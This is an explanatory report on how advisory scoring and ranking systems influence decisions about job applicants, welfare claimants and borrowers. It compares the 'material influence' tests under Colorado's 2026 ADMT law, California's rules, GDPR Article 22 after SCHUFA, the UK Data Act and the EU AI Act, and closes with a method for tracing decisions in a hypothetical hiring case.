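# Indicators that an advisory system materially influences decisions about people

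## How an advisory system can shape a decision

An advisory system is software that gives output about a case, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, to the person who formally makes the decision. Employers use these systems to sort job applicants, cities to select welfare applications for investigation, and universities to score candidates for admission. The systems are called advisory because a person signs off on the decision, regardless of how much the software changes what happens to the applicant or claimant.

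A case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an employer's tool that asks job candidates a set of questions and scores each candidate red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager rejects the red candidates, the score has already determined who gets considered, and ICO classes those rejections as solely automated.

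The case names no employer, and its evidence is weaker than an inspection would provide. According to ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a summary of the same project, more than 30 employers spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, and ICO neither audited nor investigated them. ICO's *Key findings* adds that the work covered organisational processes and not outcomes for candidates, so it does not count how many people lost a job because of a colour rating. However, ICO frequently saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to open the answers of low scorers, even though the employers mostly believed their tools only supported decisions.

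### Outputs, outcomes and the person between them

The output is whatever the system produces about a case, such as the colour in the ICO example. The outcome is what happens to the affected person, including delay and closer scrutiny as well as approval or refusal. The decision-maker is the person with the formal power to decide.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish the decision-maker, such as a physician who sees an alert, from the "decision-recipient", such as the patient. They assume that the tool can affect the patient only through the physician's decision. This assumption suits their setting, a single recommendation about a yes-or-no choice. It fits less well where an output also determines who waits or who faces an investigator, because the output then affects the person before anyone has decided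 the case.

Medicare's WISeR pilot shows why delay should be counted among the outcomes. Since January 2026, patients in six US states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies handle the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within the first three months, federal officials wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Backlogs can have causes unrelated to software, but a rule about denials doesn't help patients who are still waiting for a decision.

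### Influence as a counterfactual

An output influences an outcome if a different output, or none, would have changed the outcome or its probability, with the rest of the case unchanged. The definition includes probability because the same official might approve a file on Monday and refuse it on Friday. An output that lowers the chance of approval from 60% to 40% has influenced the cases in which it appears, even though nobody can identify which refusals it caused.

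It follows that agreement between person and system does not prove influence. Take two applicants:

- Applicant A: the system recommends refusal, and the officer, who would have refused anyway, refuses.
- Applicant B: the system recommends refusal, and the officer, who would otherwise have approved, refuses.

The file looks the same for both, but the output influenced only B's refusal. A log with 95% agreement is therefore equally consistent with a system that determines nearly every decision and one that merely predicts what officers would decide without it. An override, a decision that departs from the output, does not prove independence either. A loan officer who planned a limit of £10,000 but sets £5,000 after seeing a suggestion of £2,000 has rejected the suggestion but still moved most of the way towards it.

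Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether scores influenced admissions decisions or merely agreed with them at a selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each of 19,545 applications. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that could happen without the scores influencing the officers. To test for influence, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Where the two models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21).

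The data behind the null result barely exclude an effect of one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants in that group were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would have meant a quarter more admissions. Officers also saw a score on every application, so the experiment cannot show what they would have decided without one.

"Absent" can also mean two different things. An official may have the system but not see its output on one case, or may never have had the system at all. Wang and Baiocchi treat these as separate effects, because past exposure changes how people decide unaided. An official who has used a risk score for two years may still apply its categories when the score is hidden, in which case a comparison with those cases would understate the system's effect.

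Both the system and the person can influence a decision. The ICO gives a contrasting example in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with the CVs also available, before deciding. The ICO reasonably counts this as meaningful human involvement, though the ranking may still have changed the outcome in some close cases. Laws differ on how much influence matters legally. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), for example, excludes a factor that is de minimis, meaning too small to count.

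### Four routes from output to outcome

An advisory system's output can direct a decision-maker's attention, shift their judgement, change how much effort each choice takes, or limit the evidence and options they see. Most systems do more than one of these.

When there are many cases, an advisory system can shape decisions by influencing which ones get attention. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so any order or grouping that software applies will largely determine who gets a careful reading. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that proposes a reading order for CVs and leaves every decision to the hiring committee. A Dutch platform for academic vacancies now uses it. In a test on 300 synthetic CVs, a committee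 following the tool's order would see 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the CVs, compared with 95% of the CVs in an arbitrary order. No committee took part in the test, so these figures describe the order and not anyone's behaviour. But if a committee tires or stops halfway, candidates in the second half will get less attention or none, even though no member decided that they should. Position bias, the tendency to favour items high in a list, adds to the effect.

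An advisory system can also direct unwelcome attention to people. The City of Amsterdam tested an algorithm named Smart Check to help caseworkers choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, it used municipal records such as addresses, income and earlier claims to give each application a risk score, and a high score marked the application for investigation. The city conceded that investigations can be annoying for people who are entitled to assistance. An applicant who is investigated before receiving the money has a different outcome from one who receives it straight away.

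An advisory system can influence a person's judgement through two well-known tendencies. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. In a classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that those with the aid followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. They also missed events that the aid failed to announce. A tool that flags only some cases can therefore mislead people as much by failing to flag a case as by giving bad advice.

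Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to draw later estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Participants had no reason to treat the wheel as an expert, which is the main contrast with automation bias, where people let the machine replace their own checking. Anchoring can affect people who distrust the system, and it typically moves their estimate partway toward the system's number, as with the loan officer above, instead of making them adopt it.

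It is less certain how strongly either tendency affects professionals in their own work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier evidence that less experienced physicians more readily revised a diagnosis when a system disagreed with them, and describes findings on time pressure as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues point out that strong anchoring by their admissions officers should have produced better results for applicants with the more favourable score, but those applicants did not do better. The officers were experienced, read whole files and had been told to treat the score as a rough signal, and any of these conditions may explain the result. An investigator should not assume that the laboratory effect is either present or absent in a given office.

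Extra effort can deter people from correcting a problem they have already noticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Labelling data is very different from refusing someone a benefit, and the participants had little at stake. But the mechanism does not require people to trust the system, only that agreeing is quicker than disagreeing. The Dutch CV tool has a mild version of it. When a reviewer's label conflicts strongly with the score, the tool flags the conflict and asks for a second look, which it does not do when the two agree. The reviewer may still keep the label.

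The last route is to limit what the decision-maker can see or choose. The ICO found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions" at the start of recruitment, for example on the right to work in the UK, to remove applicants before a recruiter saw them. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. But in the counterfactual sense the influence is total, because a candidate who misreads the question and ticks "no" never reaches the recruiter, who therefore cannot correct the mistake. Summaries and partial displays have the same effect on a smaller scale when they leave out a fact that would have mattered.

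The table matches common features to the routes they chiefly use.

| Feature | Main route | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Attention | People read the top entries first and may never reach the bottom |
| Scores and labels | Judgement | A number or category gives the person a starting point |
| Queue position | Attention | Cases at the back wait longer and may meet a more hurried reader |
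| Escalation | Attention, then effort | A flagged case gets closer scrutiny, and clearing it takes more work |
| Defaults | Effort | The suggested result stands unless the person acts to change it |
| Omission | Evidence and options | The person cannot weigh what the screen leaves out |

None of these routes requires the person to give up formal authority. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility while a human operator remains responsible for the final decision.

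A score can also exist without influencing a decision through any of these routes. Foxglove, a British campaign group, obtained an explanation of a benefit-fraud algorithm from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and that a person appears to determine the status of each claim. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review. The mixing makes this plausible, because if caseworkers received only high-scoring cases, receiving a file would itself suggest suspicion, even with the score hidden.

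### Influence, error and harm

The definition of influence does not depend on whether the output was right. Lee and colleagues also define their measure without reference to correctness, because college admissions decisions have no correct answer to compare them with. A wrong score has no influence if the officer ignores it, but a correct alert has a great deal if it leads a doctor to a diagnosis the doctor would have missed. Harm is a separate matter, since a claimant may lose a benefit because of a correct fraud flag, and a candidate may get a job because of a mistakenly favorable score.

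When Mohammadi and colleagues audited their own tool, they found that their synthetic CVs were longer for stronger candidates, so sorting by character count alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top. They generated a new set of CVs of similar length, and the tool's reading order remained sound. But a committee could not have told whether the original ranking reflected merit or length, and the ranking would have influenced how the committee read the CVs even if it was wrong.

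Automation bias is a narrower concept than influence. A common measure of it, which *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from an earlier review, counts the cases in which an erroneous output replaced a person's correct first judgement. Someone who accepts every output unread from a system that happens to be accurate would show little automation bias on this measure, despite contributing nothing to the decisions.

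Buyers often pay for an advisory system because they want it to influence decisions. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment had improved retention because the initial filtering found the "right" candidates, which is possible only if the filter changes who goes forward. Hanson reports that the companies' pay in the WISeR pilot depends on requests that did not result in a paid claim. Wang and Baiocchi treat a trial that finds no effect as a possible sign that the tool delivers its help badly. Finding that a system influences decisions therefore doesn't imply wrongdoing. Evidence of influence may appear in ordinary purchasing papers, since a business case that promises better hires or fewer paid claims shows that the buyer expects the outputs to change outcomes.

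## Legal tests for material influence

An assessor has to choose the legal test before weighing the evidence, because the same tool can fall within one law and outside another. Suppose a recruiter reads every application, understands how the ranking software works, is free to ignore it, and usually hires from the top of its list. Colorado's new rules presume that the ranking influenced the hire, and the employer must produce evidence to the contrary. California's rules don't cover the tool, because the recruiter's review is genuine. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads, because it uses personal data to evaluate people.

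The laws also differ in what the assessor has to examine. Colorado's test concerns the part an output played in a particular decision. European data protection law and California's privacy rules depend mainly on what the human reviewer did. The AI Act's test concerns how the maker intends the system to be used, so the maker has to apply it before the system is used in any decision. A finding of little influence under one law therefore doesn't establish the same under the others.

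### Colorado's two-part definition

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The Act's duties apply only when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a consequential decision. ADMT processes personal data to produce output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The list doesn't include criminal justice or immigration, so a risk score that a judge sees at a bail hearing appears to fall outside the Act, however strongly it influences the judge.

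The Colorado General Assembly gave "materially influence" two requirements, and both must hold:

- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision.
- The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The wording about affecting the outcome supports two readings. On a broad reading, ranking candidates itself affects the outcome, so proof that the software ranked them is enough. On a narrow reading, the verbs are examples of how an output might affect an outcome, and someone still has to show that it did. The narrow reading matches the counterfactual definition of influence. But the closing phrase about altering how a decision is made fits the broad reading better, since a ranking can change how a manager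 reviews applications without changing who gets the job. Much of the dispute over Colorado's rules comes from the difference between these readings.

Some influential systems fall outside the Act on either reading. The Act excludes routine routing and triage, for instance, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning, so it would not cover a caseworker's points table even if the table led to as many refusals as a machine-learning score.

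Fraud prevention is also excluded, but the scope of this exclusion is unclear, so anyone examining a benefit-fraud flag should address it first. The text lists identity verification, consumer identification, monitoring, and reporting controls "required under state or federal law", and that phrase may limit the whole list or only the reporting controls.

An organisation whose tool is covered must tell people that it uses the tool. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain what role the tool played, and it must offer human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. It must keep records for at least three years. Coverage doesn't imply that the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

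### Two standards for a factor too small to count

The Act doesn't define a de minimis factor, but it authorizes Colorado's Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Law, to clarify the test through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026 the department asked for comments on two alternative standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
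|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "de minimis factor" | A factor with only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | A factor that is not a substantial factor in the decision |
| If other factors mattered more | The output may still count | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Points to consider | Whether the decision-maker reviewed the output before deciding; whether the decision is consistent with it; whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output; whether their judgement was independent of it | Whether the decision-maker analysed other information; whether the output played a significantly smaller role than that information; whether that information was consistent with the outcome; whether the decision-maker had the subject knowledge and the authority to decide on it |
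| Evidence that can rebut a presumption of influence | A judgement recorded before the output was available; an output the decision-maker did not view; a decision inconsistent with the output; another documented and consistently applied criterion that settled the case, such as a minimum grade average; other persuasive evidence of independent judgement | An independent review of substantial other information; an outcome consistent with that information; authority to decide on the basis of the review; enough subject knowledge to understand the information |

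The choice of legal test matters most when the system's output is a modest input among several. Suppose an employer gives a work sample 60% of the weight, an interview 30% and an AI score 10%, and hires anyone who reaches 70 out of 100. A candidate who gets 70 on both the work sample and the interview has 63 points from those two. An AI score of 90 would bring the total to 72 and get the candidate hired, but a score of 40 would bring it to only 67, below the threshold.

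The score decides the outcome in this case, so under Standard 1 the employer could hardly call its impact trifling. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the work sample and the interview played a significantly larger role, which would make the score de minimis and take it outside the Act. A factor with little weight can still have a large effect in a close case, and Standard 2 is closer to a test of weight than of effect.

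The two lists of rebuttal evidence also prove different things. If an officer recorded a refusal before the score became available, the score cannot have caused that judgement. Standard 2's evidence shows that the officer carried out a proper review, but not that the score had no influence on it. An officer who sees a high risk score, reads the whole file with that number in mind and then refuses could satisfy every item on Standard 2's list.

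Standard 2 still has a practical advantage. Few offices make people commit to a view before the score appears, and documenting a review is easier than proving that the score had no effect on someone's thinking. Under Standard 1, an employer whose managers read every file thoroughly might have no way of showing it.

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) compared both standards with current workflows and concluded that businesses could more easily keep their technology outside the Act under Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), the US securities industry's trade association, supported Standard 2 and asked the department to strengthen it and to recognise that automated sorting of cases for human review is not material influence. That rule would be lenient towards tools like the red, amber and green scores in the UK regulator's example, where a manager formally reviewed everyone but gave those scored red only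 a glance. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, asked for a higher threshold, arguing that Colorado's is "significantly lower" than California's.

### The presumption and the objection to it

Both August standards contained the same presumption of material influence. It applied to an output that constrains the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference. Three conditions had to hold:

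- The output pertains to the person whom the decision concerns.
- The decision-maker reviews the output before or during the decision, or the organisation uses it to screen the data that the decision-maker sees.
- The output is consistent with the outcome.

The words about screening extend the presumption to scores that the decision-maker never sees, so an employer that filters applications by score can't avoid the presumption by hiding the scores from the manager who reviews the remaining applications.

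On 6 October 2026 the department issued an interim draft that adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described the draft's main provisions and objected to several. Rule 2.2 defined a de minimis factor by reference to the "significantly larger role" of other factors. Rule 6.1 set out the presumption and the evidence that could rebut it, and Rule 6.2 gave examples. The draft also accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as rebuttal evidence. In August, these had appeared only under Standard 1.

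The Chamber welcomed Standard 2 but objected to the condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome". It argued that this condition treats correlation as causation, because a decision meets it even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. The presumption therefore captures more decisions as the tool becomes more accurate. The Chamber added that the Act requires an output to affect the outcome, and agreement alone doesn't show that it did.

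A recruiter and a tool can agree often without the tool influencing the recruiter. Suppose each independently rejects 90% of applicants. They would both reject 81% of applicants and both accept 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Among the applicants the recruiter rejected, the tool would agree in 90% of cases. Two assessors of the same applications would normally agree more often than that, even if neither influenced the other.

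But a presumption determines who must produce evidence and is not a finding of cause. The employer has the notes, the access logs and the reviewer, while a rejected applicant usually has only a short letter. The Chamber's trained reviewer could rebut the presumption even under the draft the Chamber was criticising, because that draft counted independent review of substantial information as rebuttal evidence. The presumption mainly burdens employers that review carefully but keep no record of it. Employers that fail to rebut it must notify, explain and reconsider, so the presumption does not have to be as accurate as a finding of discrimination would.

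The Chamber wanted the department to drop the consistency condition and base the test on the qualities of the review, including the reviewer's authority and subject knowledge. That would not solve the problem of causation, because a knowledgeable reviewer with full authority can still be swayed by the score. Standard 2 also lets the employer rely on a correlation, since the employer may point out that the outcome was consistent with the *other* information. If the score and the rest of the file both supported refusal, the outcome's consistency with the file is no better evidence of causation than its consistency with the score.

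The consistency condition can also exclude decisions that the system did influence. If a loan officer moves only partway towards a suggested limit, the suggestion has changed the outcome, but the lender could say that the decision was inconsistent with it.

Crenshaw also asked the department to confirm that fixed "if-then" cut-offs are not covered ADMT, on the ground that such tools exercise no discretion. Yet the Act's definition covers technology that uses computation to generate output, and doesn't mention discretion. A rigid cut-off can have more influence than a sophisticated score, because nobody needs to weigh it. A better test is whether the employer would have applied the same cut-off by hand, since in that case the software has only made the sorting faster.

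Consumer groups wanted the opposite kind of change. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026), advocacy groups for privacy, consumer protection and children's safety, proposed ways to define material influence in comments submitted in July. EPIC (2026) reported that the groups asked the department to close loopholes in the Act itself. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules" would let organisations continue to avoid responsibility.

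The argument for a wider test is strongest where an organisation controls both the tool and the evidence about its use. Under Standard 2, the employer decides how much other information its managers see, writes the procedure that gives them authority, and keeps the notes that later count as rebuttal. This control doesn't make the records false, but a written procedure can satisfy the standard even when managers read the score before the file, and an applicant can't tell whether they do. However, a wider test would require notices for many tools that hardly affect decisions, and people may stop reading notices if they receive them for everything.

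### What Colorado adopted in November

The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters that quotes them. As of 3 December the rules were not yet final, so an assessor should take the wording from the official version.

The adopted rules keep the general approach of Standard 2. The evidence an employer can offer includes an independent review of substantial information other than the output, by someone with the authority and expertise to conduct it. The reviewer must also have "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review. Neither August standard included this time requirement, which may be the hardest to meet in high-volume hiring. For example, an employer with 10,000 applications and two recruiters could have an excellent written review procedure and still be unable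 to show that anyone had time to follow it.

The presumption may also have changed. According to Staney, it arises when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews the output "before or during the decision-making process". Staney does not mention a requirement that the decision match the output, and lists a decision inconsistent with the output among the evidence an employer can use in rebuttal. If this account is complete, the department has removed the condition the Chamber attacked and so widened the presumption, because reviewing the output is now enough to trigger it. The change would also resolve an oddity in the August version of Standard 1, which counted an inconsistent decision as rebuttal evidence even though the presumption could arise only when the decision was consistent with the output.

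In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager interviews the candidates, studies samples of their work and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager picks whoever the tool ranked first and considers nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

Enforcement may begin later than the law's start date. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, Staney reports. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and businesses get 60 days to cure a violation. In October the department also said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months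 between the final rules and the first obligations.

### California and "substantially replace"

California's regulations on ADMT under the California Consumer Privacy Act also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they have a much higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool counts as ADMT only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. That happens when a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who does three things:

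- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Human involvement in the regulatory sense requires all three of these. A manager who has the authority to overrule a score but doesn't understand what it measures won't keep the business outside the rules, and neither will an expert who never opens the file. When all three are present, it doesn't matter how much the output influenced the reviewer. If competent people analysed every case, California's rules would not cover an employer's tool even if an experiment showed that its scores changed one hiring decision in five.

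California's test closely resembles Colorado's Standard 2, since both depend on knowledge, analysis of other information and authority. The main difference is that in Colorado an employer whose managers looked at a score starts out covered by the Act and has to argue that it is not, while in California the absence of human involvement is part of the definition of ADMT.

The two laws also cover different organisations and decisions. California's rules apply only to businesses that have about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. It also covers decisions about insurance, essential government services and public benefits, which California's list of significant decisions leaves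 out.

California's notices can help an assessor even when a different law applies. Before using ADMT, a covered business must tell people how it uses the output, whether the output is the sole factor or one of several, and what role humans play. A business that describes a score as the sole factor in its California notice would struggle to argue that the same score is de minimis in Colorado.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

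California's focus on human involvement has a European predecessor. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent, each with safeguards.

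In guidelines they revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The guidelines require more than a token gesture from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU then took a different approach to the problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21).

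SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency about its data and method. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it withheld the weighting of the individual elements as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

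The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. One reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't use her right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the lender usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

The SCHUFA judgment does not set a percentage at which a decision "draws strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court relied on this finding. An assessor can look for the same pattern by measuring the refusal rate among applicants with low scores. The overall rate at which decisions match the score can hide this pattern. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 100 have a low score, and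 refuses 97 of those. Of the other 900, it approves 500 and refuses 400, mostly because of income or existing debts. The bank's decisions match the score in only about 60% of all cases, which could suggest that it decides independently of the score, even though it refuses 97% of applicants with low scores.

Even 97% does not prove influence, since the applicants with low scores may have had poor finances that the bank would have noticed anyway. Drawing strongly on a score implies that the bank used it, so an assessor also needs the lending policy, the officers' instructions, or cases in which the score and the rest of the file supported different decisions.

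The score in SCHUFA came from a separate company. Where one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because the person can ask that organisation for an explanation. The assessor can then focus on whether the employee's review was more than a formality. Colorado's department asked in its August notice who should carry the duties if a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the output. Under SCHUFA, the organisation that produces the score can itself be a decision-maker.

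The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, with the new provisions in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now generally make them if they provide safeguards such as information, a chance to contest the decision, and human intervention, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but are not bound by it, because the judgment came after the UK had left the EU.

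### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The EU's AI Act applies to some of the same systems but concerns their design more than any single decision. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, education, policing, migration and the courts. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027 and include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

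Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such a system as one without an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it, can't rely on that general description alone. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the recital illustrates:

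- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or detecting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The recital's example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading.
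- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment, such as indexing files, searching them or translating them.

The exemptions for improving finished work and for detecting patterns both require a person to have done the work before the system acts. Colorado's Standard 1 similarly accepted a judgement recorded before the output was available. A tool that scores essays before the teacher reads them fails this timing requirement, even if the same tool would qualify when used to check the grades afterwards.

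Sellers of advisory systems have more reason to claim the exemption for preparatory tasks than any other, because every score or shortlist comes before a decision. But the recital's examples all involve handling material rather than judging people, and an estimate of how well a candidate will perform is already part of the assessment the recruiter is supposed to make.

Most systems that score people cannot qualify for an exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Ranking candidates from their CVs is profiling, as is calculating a credit score or predicting whether a claimant will commit fraud. Detecting duplicate applications is not profiling, because it evaluates the documents and not the applicants.

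A later human decision is not one of the four conditions, so marketing a ranking tool as "decision support" does not take it out of the high-risk category. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it would make little sense for having a human reviewer to remove a system from that category.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026, covering scores and rankings, human involvement, and systems that combine several functions, among other things. Assessors should check for a final version before citing them, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts. For combined systems, the wording of Article 6(3) is a starting point, because it applies the exemption to an AI system rather than to a feature. If a product translates CVs and then ranks the candidates, the translation might be exempt on its own, but that doesn't exempt the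 whole product.

Because the test depends on intended use, the best evidence is often the provider's instructions, sales material and contract, written before any decision took place. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can demand to see it. A customer can also take on the provider's duties, as when an employer repurposes a file-search tool that was not high-risk and uses it to rank applicants.

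### The thresholds compared

The table lists the tests by how easily they cover an advisory system, from most to least. The order is approximate because the tests concern different things, and the last two rows are nearly tied.

| Test | What brings a system within it | Effect of a genuine human review | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A listed high-risk use with no exemption; profiling rules out every exemption | None, if the person decides after seeing the output | 2 December 2027 |
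| Colorado, Standard 1 | An output with more than a trifling impact that affects the outcome | Helps if the judgement was independent of the output | Proposed in August 2026; not adopted |
| Colorado, November 2026 rules, following Standard 2 | An output that is a substantial factor and affects the outcome, with a presumption of influence | Can rebut the presumption if the employer has evidence of it | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
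| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | A decision-maker who draws strongly on a score, or whose own review is a token gesture | Takes the decision outside Article 22 unless the reviewer still draws strongly on the score | GDPR since 25 May 2018; judgment of 7 December 2023 |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions | February 2026 |
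| California, "substantially replace" | Output used for a significant decision without human involvement | Takes the tool outside the rules if the reviewer meets all three requirements | 1 January 2027 |

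## Tracing a decision and listing what the system does to it

Whichever legal test applies, an assessor has to find out what the system did in actual cases. The practical method is to trace the organisation's past decisions back through the software and list in a register every feature that could have affected them. Each entry covers what the feature does, when it acts and the supporting evidence.

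The word "advisory" in a contract or policy can't replace tracing the decision, because it only describes who signs it. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a briefing on immigration decisions for Canada's parliamentary question time, officers "remain central to immigration processing". The immigration department's inventory, the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, includes a tool that makes the final approval decision on some applications for electronic travel authorisation. Both statements can be true, since officers still handle other applications, but someone who read only the briefing wouldn't know that software alone approves some travellers.

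Written procedures have the same weakness. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's recruitment findings, mentions a recruiter who never opens a candidate's video before the rejection goes out. If the employer's policy told recruiters to watch every video, only the timestamps would show that this one hadn't.

### The hiring case

In the invented example used from here on, an employer has 1,000 applicants for 20 posts. Its tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, lists them from highest score to lowest, and uses the score to label each one strong, possible or weak. It pre-selects "reject" for the weak applicants and writes a three-line summary of every application. Recruiters open 150 files and interview 60 of those applicants. The employer calls the tool advisory because a recruiter confirms every rejection.

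### Step 1: name the decision and the outcomes that count

"Who gets the 20 posts" is too narrow a description of the decision, because most applicants drop out long before anyone compares finalists. The hiring case has four outcomes:

- 20 people get a post.
- 40 people have an interview but don't get a post.
- 90 people have their file opened but don't get an interview.
- 850 people never have their file opened.

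The last two groups may receive identical letters, so the assessor should ask for the status codes in the applicant database as well as the letter templates. Codes such as "on hold" can also reveal delays that the policy doesn't mention.

Official texts support counting these earlier outcomes. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* has an example in which a tool selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer must notify the other 77. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself, whatever the investigation finds.

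### Step 2: work backwards from finished cases

The assessor should draw cases from every outcome group, and add some that fell close to a cut-off and some in which the recruiter did not follow the system's output. In the hiring case, a sample of only opened files would miss 85% of the applicants.

For each case, the assessor starts with the letter and works back step by step to the application, asking questions such as who confirmed the rejection, whether that person had opened the file, and how the case reached them. This shows the route the case actually took, including any filter that removed it before a person was involved, whereas procedure manuals usually start at intake and describe the intended route.

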